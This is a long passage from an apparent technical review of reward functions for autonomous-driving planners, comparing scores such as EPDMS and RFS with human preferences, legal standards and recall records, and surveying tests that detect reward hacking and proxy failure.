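Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured how using EPDMS as the reward changes a planner's driving. They started with a policy trained to imitate human drivers. For each scene, their algorithm samples a group of paths, compares each path's reward with the group's average, and makes the better paths more likely. They tested the policies on harder scenes, so the scores below are not comparable with those above. The last column gives the average distance from the human path over four seconds.

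| Training | EPDMS | Progress | No collision | On road | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 65.1 | 83.6 | 95.3 | 78.9 | 2.54 m |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 44.5 | 96.8 | 89.1 | 62.5 | 9.05 m |
| EPDMS | 61.2 | 94.4 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 6.90 m |
| Constrained method | 77.4 | 79.6 | 95.7 | 92.8 | 3.36 m |

Training on EPDMS made the policy drive further, crash more often and stray nearly three times as far from the human path. The policy's EPDMS also fell, so although these changes look like proxy failure, it hadn't learned to maximise its reward.

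Girgis and colleagues blame the multiplication in the formula. It makes EPDMS a strict test but a poor training target, because if every path in a group breaks one of the main rules, they all score zero and the algorithm learns nothing about which was closest to being acceptable.

The weighted sum avoids those zeros but did even worse. It gave equal weight to the two safety terms, driving direction and the average of the remaining terms. All three rule terms fell, so the policy probably scored worse on its own reward in the test scenes too. According to Girgis and colleagues, the algorithm rescales rewards within each group in a way that gives extra influence to terms that vary a lot, so the effective weights in training differ from those the designer chose.

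The constrained method rewards the second half of the EPDMS formula and sets targets for the policy to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The penalty for breaking a rule grows when the policy misses that rule's target and shrinks when it meets it. The method also rescales each term separately before combining them. The policy didn't reach the targets in the test scenes, but it had the highest EPDMS of any trained policy in the comparison.

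In this case the score rose by 12 points and the distance from the human path rose by about a third. The gain came mainly from staying on the road. Progress fell slightly, so the planner didn't raise its score by hurrying. As in the comparisons with human drivers above, distance alone doesn't show whether the driving got worse, because the imitation policy stayed closest to the human path but left the road in about a fifth of the scenes.

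Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, found a related problem with a planner that takes the desired score as an input. Without two refinements, requesting a higher score made overall results worse, because the planner gave up safety for progress.

This follows from the shape of the score. When a car approaches a stationary queue, each extra metre earns a little more progress, until one metre too many causes a collision and the score drops to zero. The highest-scoring path therefore stops just short of a collision, where a small error can reduce the score to zero. To give the planner more detail about where the score drops, Li and colleagues recorded the time to collision and whether the car was on the road at each moment instead of once per path. They also added a little noise to the progress and overall scores during training, so that the planner relied on them less. The refined planner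 scored 92.8, with progress of 90.1. It went further than the human drivers, but its safety scores kept its total below theirs.

### Which path people prefer

These scores don't show whether people would choose the highest-scoring paths. Two projects have tested automatic judges against people's choices between pairs of planned paths. In DriveJudge (2026), EPDMS matched people's choices in 56.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In DriveCritic (2025), a learned critic built on a vision-language model matched people's choices in 76.0% of pairs.

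These rates depend strongly on the scenes chosen. DriveCritic concentrated on difficult scenes in which the right choice depends on context, and such ambiguous pairs lower any judge's agreement, including a second person's. The people who compared the Gran Turismo policies didn't always agree either. If most pairs had consisted of a clean drive and a crash, EPDMS would surely have done far better. The two rates also come from different projects, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better the critic is.

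Even so, 56.5% is very low, since a judge that chose correctly on 13% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would do as well. This is a serious limitation for a training target, because training moves a planner towards the kind of cases selected for DriveCritic. Once a planner has learned to avoid obvious crashes, most of its remaining choices are between two paths that both look acceptable, and EPDMS gives little indication of which one people would prefer.

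### Raters' scores as a reward

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) evaluates a driving path by comparing it with up to three paths that human raters have scored for the same scene. A path gets a high RFS if it ends up close to a highly rated one. The metric compares the car's position with each rated path at 3 and 5 seconds, allows some deviation, lowers the score beyond that, and uses the rated path that gives the best result.

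Human ratings allow for more than one good answer. If raters approve of both braking behind a cyclist and overtaking, a planner can do either. The recorded human driver is only one of the candidates, with an average score of 8.13.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner with RFS as the reward and identified two ways to game it:

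- Only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds count. A path can swerve or jump between them without losing points, as long as the car is in the right place at those two moments.
- Only the best match counts. A planner can learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy in the training scenes, and this may not carry over to new ones.

Their training reward closes the first gap by checking the position every second from 1 to 5. For the second, it replaces the best match with a weighted average over the rated paths:

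$$\tilde R_a=\sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\,y_p\,d_{p,a}.$$

Here $y_p$ is the raters' score for path $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the planner's position at time $a$ moves away from that path. The setting $\tau$ controls how much more the highly rated paths count. The planner can't influence the weights, because they depend only on the raters' scores.

Suppose raters gave one path 9 and another 6, and the two are too far apart for any single path to match both. Under the best-match rule, copying the first earns 9 points and copying the second earns 6. With $\tau=0.3$, the value Lu and colleagues chose, the rewards are about 6.4 and 1.7, so the reward favors the first path much more strongly.

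Averaging could itself create a gap between the score and good driving. Suppose one rated path stops before a junction, another clears it, and both score 9. Copying either earns at least 4.5 points. If a position halfway between them has $d=0.6$ for both, stopping in the middle of the junction earns 5.4. Whether stopping there ever scores higher than copying a rated path depends on how far apart the paths are and how quickly $d$ falls. Under the best-match rule, stopping there would still earn 5.4, but copying either path would earn 9.

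Lu and colleagues compared several versions of the reward. They trained on 338 sequences and measured the standard RFS on 100 others. The table shows the best result from each training run.

| Training reward | Standard RFS on held-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Standard RFS | 7.990 |
| Extra time points only | 7.965 |
| Weighted average only, $\tau=1$ | 8.147 |
| Both, $\tau=1$ | 8.130 |
| Both, $\tau=0.3$ | 8.211 |

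The weighted average seems to help a little, but 100 sequences are too few, and the differences too small, to be sure. The extra time points made no clear difference, but this test was unlikely to detect one because the standard RFS doesn't measure what happens between 3 and 5 seconds. A planner that stopped swerving during that interval would not score higher for it.

Lu and colleagues derived both ways of gaming RFS from the formula, and they give no example of the first, a path that swerves between the two scored moments. They do say that one training run, which drew all of its candidate paths for a scene from one predicted type of manoeuvre, showed "the standard signature of reward hacking". Their evidence is that RFS kept rising on the training sequences, to 8.156, while it fell on the held-out ones. But RFS was the measure on both sets of sequences, so ordinary overfitting would look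 the same. The run also used the modified reward, so it isn't evidence that the standard one gets gamed.

Their main method avoided that decline by making the planner try eight types of manoeuvre in every scene, such as braking, turning and changing lanes. Its RFS rose from 7.696 to 8.211 on the held-out sequences and from 7.369 to 8.631 on all 438 sequences. If every sequence counts equally in the overall score, the gain on the training sequences was about 1.5 points, nearly three times the gain on the held-out ones. Much of what the planner learned was therefore specific to the scenes it had trained on.

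The final score of 8.211 is only slightly above the human drivers' 8.13, and it comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out sequences.

### What beating the human score means

In difficult scenes, a planner with a PDMS above 94.8 can nearly always find a four-second path that stays on the road, avoids replayed traffic and makes good progress. TransFuser, an older planner in Rao and colleagues' comparison, scores only 84.0.

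Some of the gains over human drivers may also be real improvements. Lian and colleagues used their planner to adjust recorded human paths in scenes where the human's EPDMS was below 80. The average traffic-light score rose from 70.4 to 77.5, and the lane-keeping score from 46.2 to 66.5. If the labels were right, the adjusted paths crossed fewer red lights than the original ones.

But four seconds is a very short drive, and on a real road a planner has to deal with the effects of its own small mistakes. Rao and colleagues tested planners in the HUGSIM simulator, where each action changes what the planner sees next. DriveSTA-Scale, which has the highest PDMS in the table above (95.6), completed an average of only 56% of each route over 345 drives, with 84.5% on the easy routes and 40.6% on the extreme ones. These results show that a PDMS of 95.6 doesn't mean the planner is ready to drive. They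 don't measure the gap between the planner and a person, because Rao and colleagues give no human results for these routes.

A higher PDMS didn't always mean better performance on these longer drives either. The refinement step in DriveSTA-Scale raised PDMS by about half a point and average route completion by two points, but it reduced completion on the extreme routes from 44.6% to 40.6%.

Cao and colleagues offer the best evidence that NAVSIM scores reflect performance on longer drives. Across 83 planners, they found a correlation of 0.89 between nuPlan's score for full simulated drives and a reduced version of EPDMS with a second stage that tests planners from positions slightly off the human path. A single four-second test gave 0.83. However, the comparison predates the 2026 planners trained on these scores, and average speed also looked like a good measure of traffic flow until policies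 trained on it. nuPlan's score is also closely related to PDMS, so the correlation is between two formulas, neither of which includes human judgement.

The progress term is the hardest part of the result to interpret, because it treats all slow driving alike. Lian and colleagues found that in scenes where the human drivers scored below 85, the drivers made only 60% of the possible progress, but had no collisions and stayed on the road. They call this bad human behaviour, and some of those drivers may well have been dawdling. Others may have slowed down for a child standing near the kerb. If the child stayed there, a planner that drives past at full speed hits nothing and scores higher than the driver who slowed down.

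## Legal standards and evidence from public roads

A driving policy that slows down for a child near the kerb can lose points on NAVSIM. Under Britain's draft standard, self-driving vehicles should show this kind of caution by predicting hazards and acting early. Legal standards cover much of what driving scores leave out, but most are hard to quantify.

### The careful and competent driver in Britain

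Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. For safety, the transport secretary must publish a statement of principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

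In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

The government considered a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out of the draft. It expects early British fleets to be too small to produce statistically significant results, and it doubts the quality of local collision records. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

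Detecting a modest difference in crash rates takes a lot of driving. Suppose human drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, the US figure that Gigaflow's developers used. A fleet with exactly 20% fewer crashes would have to drive about 80 million km before the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 96 crashes and the fleet about 77. The developer would probably have updated the policy several times by then, so the result would describe a mixture of policies.

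The draft principles describe behaviour instead, and some would be much easier to write into a reward than others.

| Draft principle | Could a reward express it? |
|---|---|
| Obey traffic law and the Highway Code | Largely, for speed limits and red lights; less easily where the right action depends on context |
| Keep smooth, stable control | Partly, through measures such as jerk |
| Respond to hazards proactively | Only through proxies such as time to collision |
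| Behave in a way others understand | Only through proxies such as similarity to human driving |
| Avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group | Not with a single total; each group needs its own limit |
| Operate only within design limits | Easily for a map boundary, but not for recognising that a situation is too difficult |

The principle about groups matters because a fleet can make the roads safer overall while making them more dangerous for some people. Suppose a fleet cuts injuries to car occupants from 100 to 50 a year but raises injuries to pedestrians from 20 to 30. A reward that counts every injury equally would score this fleet as an improvement, because the total falls from 120 to 80. With a constrained method like the one Girgis and colleagues used, a developer could set a separate limit on pedestrian injuries, if it could estimate such rare injuries well enough.

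Under another principle, the human data that developers use for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following traffic rules. Ordinary recordings would need filtering to meet this standard, so they are also a questionable source for a base policy.

### A human driver written as a formula

UN Regulation 157 comes closer to a numerical standard. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) includes two models of a competent and careful driver in its guidance on three emergencies. In one of these emergencies, the cut-in, another car suddenly moves into the lane ahead. If the model driver could avoid the collision by braking, the collision counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid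 it.

The first model works as follows in a cut-in:

1. The driver starts to notice the other car once it strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds. Braking reaches its full strength of 0.774 g after 0.6 seconds.

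From these numbers one can work out the smallest gap, in metres, at which this driver avoids a collision:

$$d=1.75\,\Delta v-0.46+\frac{(\Delta v-2.28)^2}{15.2}.$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the driver's speed minus the other car's, in metres per second. The formula applies when $\Delta v$ is more than 2.28 m/s, and the gap is measured when the other car leaves its usual position in its lane. A driver at 60 km/h needs a gap of about 10 m to avoid a car that cuts in at 40 km/h.

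A developer could easily turn this into a reward by penalising every preventable collision in simulation, but the reward would have its own loophole. At 70 km/h, the same driver needs about 16.5 m. If the other car cuts in 12 m ahead, a collision counts as preventable at 60 km/h but not at 70. A policy trained on this reward alone could therefore avoid a penalty by approaching faster. EPDMS has a similar problem, because its filter waives a rule wherever the human driver broke it. Regulation 157 sets other requirements, so a system couldn't win approval just by exploiting this loophole.

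The driver in the second model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. Two scores between 0 and 1 measure the risk. One rises when the gap is shorter than a cautious driver would want, and the other when a collision is imminent. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 0, the driver brakes at 2 m/s², half the model's comfortable braking rate. As the second score rises, braking increases from 4 to 6 m/s².

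In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded from volunteers driving in the United States. In each, another car cut in and the driver avoided a crash by braking. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier, possibly because it is too sensitive to sideways movement by the other car.

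The test was somewhat unfair to the models because it used only near-crashes, which guaranteed that the human drivers had a perfect record. This probably doesn't explain the three crashes, since only three of the 685 events in the initial search were crashes. Olleja and colleagues also left out distracted drivers, which is reasonable for a comparison with a careful driver. Their results suggest that a policy could match the first model and still be worse than attentive people at avoiding crashes when another vehicle cuts in. A policy trained to match the second might brake when people would see no need to.

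### The 2026 UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in general. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists the main text as UN Regulation No. 185. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this regulation and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 form a framework that countries such as Canada still have to write into their own law. The expected date of entry into force was about a month after adoption in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but early 2027 in the British consultation paper, which was published shortly before the vote.

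The new rules also require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A summary of draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls this a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and could compare their system with a model driver, a list of behaviours, or both. This flexibility suits a standard that nobody has fully specified, but it also lets a manufacturer choose the comparison that makes its system look best.

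Bennett Jones, a law firm, also reports that a system can't rely on learning that modifies it in real time on the road. A policy therefore can't learn a new exploit while it carries passengers. It could still have learned one in its original training, or learn one when the developer retrains it for an update.

### Recalls and undisclosed rewards

In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because their Full Self-Driving Beta software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla had designed the software to do this at junctions where the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians, and it disabled the feature with a software update. Because Tesla chose this behavior deliberately, it is not evidence of reward hacking. The Tartu policies also failed to stop at empty junctions, but because their reward gave them no reason to stop.

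Waymo's December 2025 recall covered about 3,000 robotaxis whose software could let them drive past stopped school buses. The cause could have been a perception error, a faulty hand-written rule, or a learned policy that gave too much weight to progress. The recall alone doesn't establish which, so calling it proxy failure would be a guess.

To trace either kind of behaviour to a reward, an investigator would need to know that the policy was trained by reinforcement learning, and with which reward. The investigator could then apply Knox and colleagues' check by comparing the return from the actual drive with the return from a lawful version of it. A record of the car's speed and position describes only the actual drive and contains no rewards for either version.

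Approval files may not reveal the reward function to the public either. Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to explain the system's functions and control strategies to the approval authority. The manufacturer keeps some confidential analysis data and intellectual property but must let inspectors see them. A reward function would probably be part of this confidential material, so an inspector might be able to examine it.

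Developers publish some reward functions. Gigaflow's developers, who worked at Apple, described all nine terms of its reward, but they tested that policy in simulation. Readers can't learn from such a paper how another company trained the cars it has on the road.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that runs in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. One of the paper's contact addresses is at the carmaker Changan. The policy learned from expert driving, so the problems they report are not evidence that it hacked a designed reward.

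### What takeovers reveal

Takeovers show where the person supervising a car would not let it continue. Ren and colleagues' fleet records the 30 seconds of driving before each takeover and the 30 seconds after it, along with the paths the policy was planning. Of the raw records, 35.8% involved navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% avoiding obstacles. A count of takeovers can therefore give a missed turn the same weight as heading towards a pedestrian.

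The driver's response is also an imperfect guide to what the car should have done. Drivers sometimes intervene when the policy's plan was reasonable, and sometimes only after the car should already have reacted. A policy that copies the recorded response may learn to avoid reasonable manoeuvres or to react late.

Ren and colleagues used 11,162 takeover recordings to correct for this:

1. They moved the human's correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, and added the policy's own planned paths and random variations of them.
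2. They trained a network, the scorer, to rate these paths. It learned to prefer paths close to recorded driving, except in the six seconds before a takeover, where it learned to rate the recorded path lower.
3. In those six seconds, they replaced the recorded path with the scorer's favourite if that path scored clearly higher.
4. They trained the policy to imitate the resulting set of paths.

They then tested several ways of using the same recordings on 587 difficult scenes they had reconstructed from other takeovers. In "obstacle scenes", the car has to pass an obstacle despite oncoming traffic.

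| Training | Success in all scenes (%) | Success in obstacle scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 70.9 | 40.8 |
| Copying the recordings | 75.3 | 38.8 |
| Training directly on the scorer's ratings | 77.3 | 36.7 |
| Imitating the corrected paths | 81.6 | 51.0 |

In the third row, the learned score is the reward. Ren and colleagues suggest that the policy may have moved towards paths unlike those the scorer was trained on, where its ratings were less reliable. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, but the results don't establish proxy failure, because the policy still improved overall and succeeded in about two fewer of the 49 obstacle scenes. Testing for proxy failure would require tracking both the scorer's ratings and the driving results as training continued.

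In a related comparison, relying more heavily on the scorer also didn't help and may have done some harm. When Ren and colleagues accepted the scorer's top-ranked option whenever it scored even slightly higher, throughout the automated driving, the policy succeeded in 79.4% of scenes. With their more cautious rule it succeeded in 81.4%, a difference of about 12 scenes.

The checks that Ren and colleagues list for the test cover valid output and collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, but not navigation, the most common reason people took over. The scenes also ran in log replay, so the success rates don't show how people would have responded to the new policy.

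### Why counts are proxies too

A company that used takeovers per kilometre as its target could improve the figure without improving the driving. A policy that avoided lane changes would give its supervisors fewer occasions to take over, even if it spent much of each trip stuck behind a slow lorry. The figure would also fall if supervisors became more trusting or less attentive. Comparing two companies' figures is even harder, because one company may tell its supervisors to intervene at the first doubt and the other may tell them to wait for real danger.

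Crashes are closer to what people care about, but counting them misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. The British consultation paper cites Waymo's own research, which covered 56.7 million miles (91 million km) without a human driver and reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. That is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo operates, but it wouldn't reveal a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing. Waymo later issued a recall for that behaviour.

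## Tests that detect divergence

Recalls and crash records usually expose a fault only after the policy has been driving on public roads for a while, and developers would rather find it before release. When Knox and colleagues did their audit in 2021, they had found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches what people want, and designers mostly relied on trial and error. Several tests are more systematic, and they differ mainly in what the tester needs: a trusted driver, the reward formula, a second simulator, or people willing to compare drives.

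### Comparison with a trusted policy

Alongside their traffic experiments, Pan and colleagues set up a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives an unknown policy and a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable. It has to judge whether the unknown policy is problematic without seeing the true reward. In traffic, their detectors work like this:

1. Run the unknown policy for five drives of 270 steps each.
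2. At every tenth step, take the situation the unknown policy has reached and work out how likely each policy is to choose each action there.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one score, for example by averaging them or by taking their range (the largest minus the smallest).

One of the distances is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

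where $P$ and $Q$ are the two policies' action probabilities and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from human-regularised self-play. It is 0 when the policies agree and can't exceed 0.69. Suppose a car can only accelerate or brake, and the trusted policy accelerates with probability 0.9. The distance is 0.10 if the unknown policy accelerates with probability 0.5, and 0.37 if it does so with probability 0.1. The other distance that Pan and colleagues tried, the Hellinger distance, behaves similarly.

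The detectors were judged by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

| Traffic task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Acceptable policies | AUROC, average Jensen-Shannon | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
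|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 7 | 3 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, speed monitored only near the merge | 9 | 7 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, speed instead of commute time | 7 | 16 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 | 3 | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The averaged distance did little better than a coin toss on the speed proxy, which is the one that produced the blocked ramp.

The sets are also very small. An AUROC of 88.9% at the bottleneck means the detector ordered 24 of 27 pairs correctly, and those pairs included only three acceptable policies. Moving one of the three from the bottom of the ranking to the top would have lowered the AUROC by 33 percentage points.

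A developer who uses a detector as an alarm also has to choose a threshold. Pan and colleagues report the F-1 score at the best threshold. This score combines the share of problematic policies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. At the bottleneck, where nine policies were problematic and three were acceptable, the averaged Jensen-Shannon detector scored 0.900. It can only get that score by catching all nine problematic policies and also flagging two of the three acceptable ones. On the ramp with wrong weights, all the detectors scored 0.824, which is the score for flagging every policy.

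A developer would probably see more false alarms per correct one than in these tests, because 30% to 75% of the policies in the test sets were problematic and Pan and colleagues had left out the ambiguous ones. Suppose one policy in 20 is bad, and a detector catches 80% of the bad policies but also flags 20% of the good ones. Among 1,000 policies, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

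The main weakness of distance-based tests is that they don't show whether a policy is better or worse than the trusted one. A policy that drives much better can be as far from the trusted policy as one that parks on the ramp. For the speed proxy, the trusted policy was a network with a single hidden layer of four units, so it may well have differed from both good and bad policies.

Averaging can hide a short lapse too. The detector makes 27 checks per drive. If a policy matches the trusted one except at two checks, where the distance is 0.37, its average distance is 0.027. A harmless difference in style with a distance of 0.10 at every check has an average almost four times as high. The range of distances ranks the lapse higher, at 0.37 compared with 0 for the difference in style, but it would miss a policy that is equally wrong all the time. Each detector in the study had an AUROC below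 60% on at least one task.

### Changing a drive as little as possible

The minimal-edit test from the CARLA sidewalk example shows whether the reward caused a policy's bad behaviour. It compares the return of the original drive with the return of a version edited just enough to remove the behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour. If the edited drive does, the cause is more likely to be poor learning. Measuring a policy's distance from a trusted driver doesn't show whether the reward caused the difference.

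Abouelazm and colleagues describe a case that suits this test. An obstacle blocks the road, and a policy may drive into it because the penalties for lost time add up to more than the penalty for a crash. As an invented example, suppose a reward subtracts 1 point per second and 50 for a crash, which ends the drive, and adds 100 on arrival. After 20 seconds the car hits a stationary van, for a return of −70. In the edited drive it stops behind the van, waits $W$ seconds for the van to leave, and then needs another 30 seconds to arrive. Its return is $100-20-W-30=50-W$.

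| Van leaves after | Return of the edited drive | Return of the actual drive | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | −10 | −70 | Discouraged the crash |
| 120 seconds | −70 | −70 | Neutral |
| 180 seconds | −130 | −70 | Encouraged the crash |

The policy can't predict how long a parked van will stay, so the tester should use the average wait in the training scenes. If that average is over two minutes, the reward trained the car to crash into parked vans.

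Discounting can reverse this result. If the learner discounts by 1% per step, at ten steps a second, the discounted penalty for waiting forever is only $0.1/0.01=10$ points. This is much less than the 50 points for a crash, so this learner could not have gained by hitting the van, however long it stayed. To find out whether training encouraged a behaviour, the tester has to use the discount factor from training. The undiscounted sum instead shows whether the reward expresses what the designers wanted.

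The reward calculation is exact, so any errors come from the choice of edit. The policy must be capable of the edited drive. Under the Roach reward, for example, a perfect driver never gains by waiting at a green light, but a hesitant one sometimes does. Other road users also have to respond to the change. If the tester makes the car on the ramp merge, the highway traffic slows down. A simulator can recalculate that response, but log replay can't.

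A bigger limitation is that somebody has to notice the bad behaviour first.

### Measures kept out of training

A developer who can't watch every drive can still track a few simple measures outside the reward. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, show how much such measures can reveal. They trained a model on Waymo's recordings to generate simulated traffic. A user can steer each simulated driver towards a higher return for safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration, although the model is not a reinforcement-learning policy. The steering counts as successful if the chosen return rises.

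The speed return is a sum of penalties for moving and turning fast, so slower driving scores higher and a stationary car scores highest. The table shows the results when Lu and colleagues steered three versions of the model towards a higher speed return.

| Model | Rise in speed return | Cars stalled | Average speed, relative to recordings | Cars off the road after 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
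| Early version, 40,000 training steps | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% | 34.6% |
| Later version, 200,000 steps | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% | 32.9% |
| Final version, 200,000 steps | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% | 32.5% |

The early version stopped cars that should have been moving, which made it look six times as good as the final one on return alone. Average speed shows this failure most clearly, while the off-road rate barely differs between the versions and wouldn't have alerted anyone to it.

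The stall figures need a baseline because about 63% of the cars in the final version stall without any steering. A car counts as stalled if it moves less than 0.1 m in a tenth of a second, which is equivalent to a speed below 3.6 km/h. A developer who saw only the 65.1% stall rate might have raised a false alarm.

Lu and colleagues list a new way of labelling cars among the final version's main improvements. But the later version, which still used the old labels, also hardly stalled, so something else had already fixed the stalling, perhaps the longer training.

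The same approach exposed a less obvious gap. Steering cars towards staying on the road raised the return used in training, which subtracts the average for cars on the same map, by 0.61. But the cars did slightly worse (−0.12) on a plain penalty for leaving the road or nearing its edge, and their distance from the lane centre didn't change. Lu and colleagues consider the improvement genuine relative to what is normal for each scene. However, a passenger would want the car to stay on the road, and the plain penalty shows no improvement in that.

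A held-out measure has no general error rate, because its ability to detect an exploit depends on whether the exploit changes it. Averages can miss the blocked ramp. In the invented example with 20 cars on the highway and one stopped on the ramp, fewer than 5% of the cars are stalled and the average speed goes up. The longest time any car spends on the ramp would reveal the problem, so it makes sense to track worst cases as well as averages.

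### A second simulator or rule set

Many exploits depend on the details of one simulator. A developer can freeze the policy, run it in another simulator and look for offences that the first one did not record. Sisask and colleagues used this method to find that their Tartu policies were passing red lights in the oncoming lane.

Based on the review of the recordings, about five in six of the red-light violations probably came from a mismatch in definitions. This gives a rough error rate for this kind of test, which is acceptable if somebody watches the recordings.

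A policy can also do badly in a second simulator because the car responds differently to the steering. To separate these causes, the developer can keep the original simulator and its physics and change one rule at a time. In the Tartu simulator, for instance, the developer could extend the red line across the oncoming lane, rerun the frozen policy, and count the detours directly.

Testing a policy in two simulators won't expose an exploit that depends on an assumption they share. If both use log replay, neither will show how real drivers would react to a policy that cuts in front of them. Gigaflow's tests in nuPlan and Waymax had a similar weakness, since the traffic in both used versions of the same car-following formula.

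### Searching for critical scenes

Tests in a good simulator can still miss an exploit if they never include a scene that triggers it. If an exploit appears in one scene in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random scenes will miss it about 90% of the time. An automatic search is more likely to find it. The search varies the settings of a scene, such as the number of cars and the gaps between them, runs the policy, and moves towards settings that give worse results.

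To detect proxy failure, the search should look for scenes where the proxy return is high and some held-out measure, such as the longest wait, is bad. In the on-ramp example, blocking the ramp and merging tie on average speed when there are five cars on the highway, and blocking scores higher with six or more. A search over the number of cars would reach that range within a few runs, but it would find nothing if it looked only for collisions, because a car parked on a ramp doesn't hit anyone.

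Searches for collisions also tend to find crashes that nobody could have avoided, such as a car cutting in two metres ahead. To help filter these out, the search can discard any cut-in that the first model driver in the UN guidance couldn't have handled. But this would also discard some crashes that attentive people could have avoided.

The search produces a list of scenes, which can't be turned into a crash rate because the search targets rare cases. An empty list is weak evidence of safety, since the search can vary only the settings it was given. For example, a search that varies only the number of cars will never reveal a gap in the rule for red lights.

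### Asking which drive was better

Held-out measures and searches require the tester to define bad driving in advance. People who compare drives can object to behavior that nobody listed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrected the on-ramp reward with Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method that relies on such comparisons.

In the on-ramp task, each round pairs each of 19 drives by the trained policy with each of 19 drives by a reference policy, giving 361 comparisons. The share of pairs that the proxy and the raters rank differently is a useful test result even if the designer repairs the reward by hand. It is less precise than it would be with 361 independent pairs, because all the pairs come from the same 38 drives.

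The method then adds a correction $g$ to the proxy at every step, and trains $g$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right].$$

The first term is small when the corrected reward ranks the drives as the raters did. The second term penalizes any correction to the pairs in $D^+$, which the original proxy ranked correctly. The third term applies to the pairs in $D^-$, which the proxy ranked wrongly. It penalizes any correction to the better drive, so most of the correction is to the worse one.

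Suppose the proxy gives 28.6 points to a drive that blocks the ramp and 25 to one that merges, but raters prefer the one that merges. The correction has to close the 3.6-point gap by raising the merging drive's score or lowering the blocking drive's, and the third term favours lowering. This is sensible because the merging drive came from the reference policy, which may have faults of its own. When the researchers removed the second and third terms, the corrected reward overvalued whatever the reference policy did.

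Across nine random seeds, the method significantly beat each alternative in at least one round on the other three tasks, but not in traffic. It repaired a different traffic proxy, which left out the reward for speed, after one round of comparisons. It worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, which suggests that the reference mainly has to provide a contrast.

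Because the researchers simulated the preferences, they could also vary their error rate. In a gridworld, performance fell when they doubled the noise. With that change, a pair that had been labelled correctly 90% of the time would be labelled correctly 75% of the time. Real raters may also make systematic mistakes, which this experiment didn't cover.

The test becomes less sensitive once the policy drives better than the reference. For example, the reference might merge hesitantly while the new policy merges smoothly but tailgates. Raters may still prefer the new policy's drives, and the proxy also ranks them higher, so the method makes no correction and the tailgating remains. Comparing the new policy's drives with each other might reveal the tailgating. But when the researchers made half of the comparisons this way, learning became slower or less stable on some tasks.

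In principle, a designer could also inspect $g$ to see where the original reward was wrong. But $g$ would only be a rough guide, because the preferences apply to whole drives of 300 steps and don't identify the seconds that made one drive worse.

### When a test becomes a training target

Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but they warn that the policy will then optimise against the detector.

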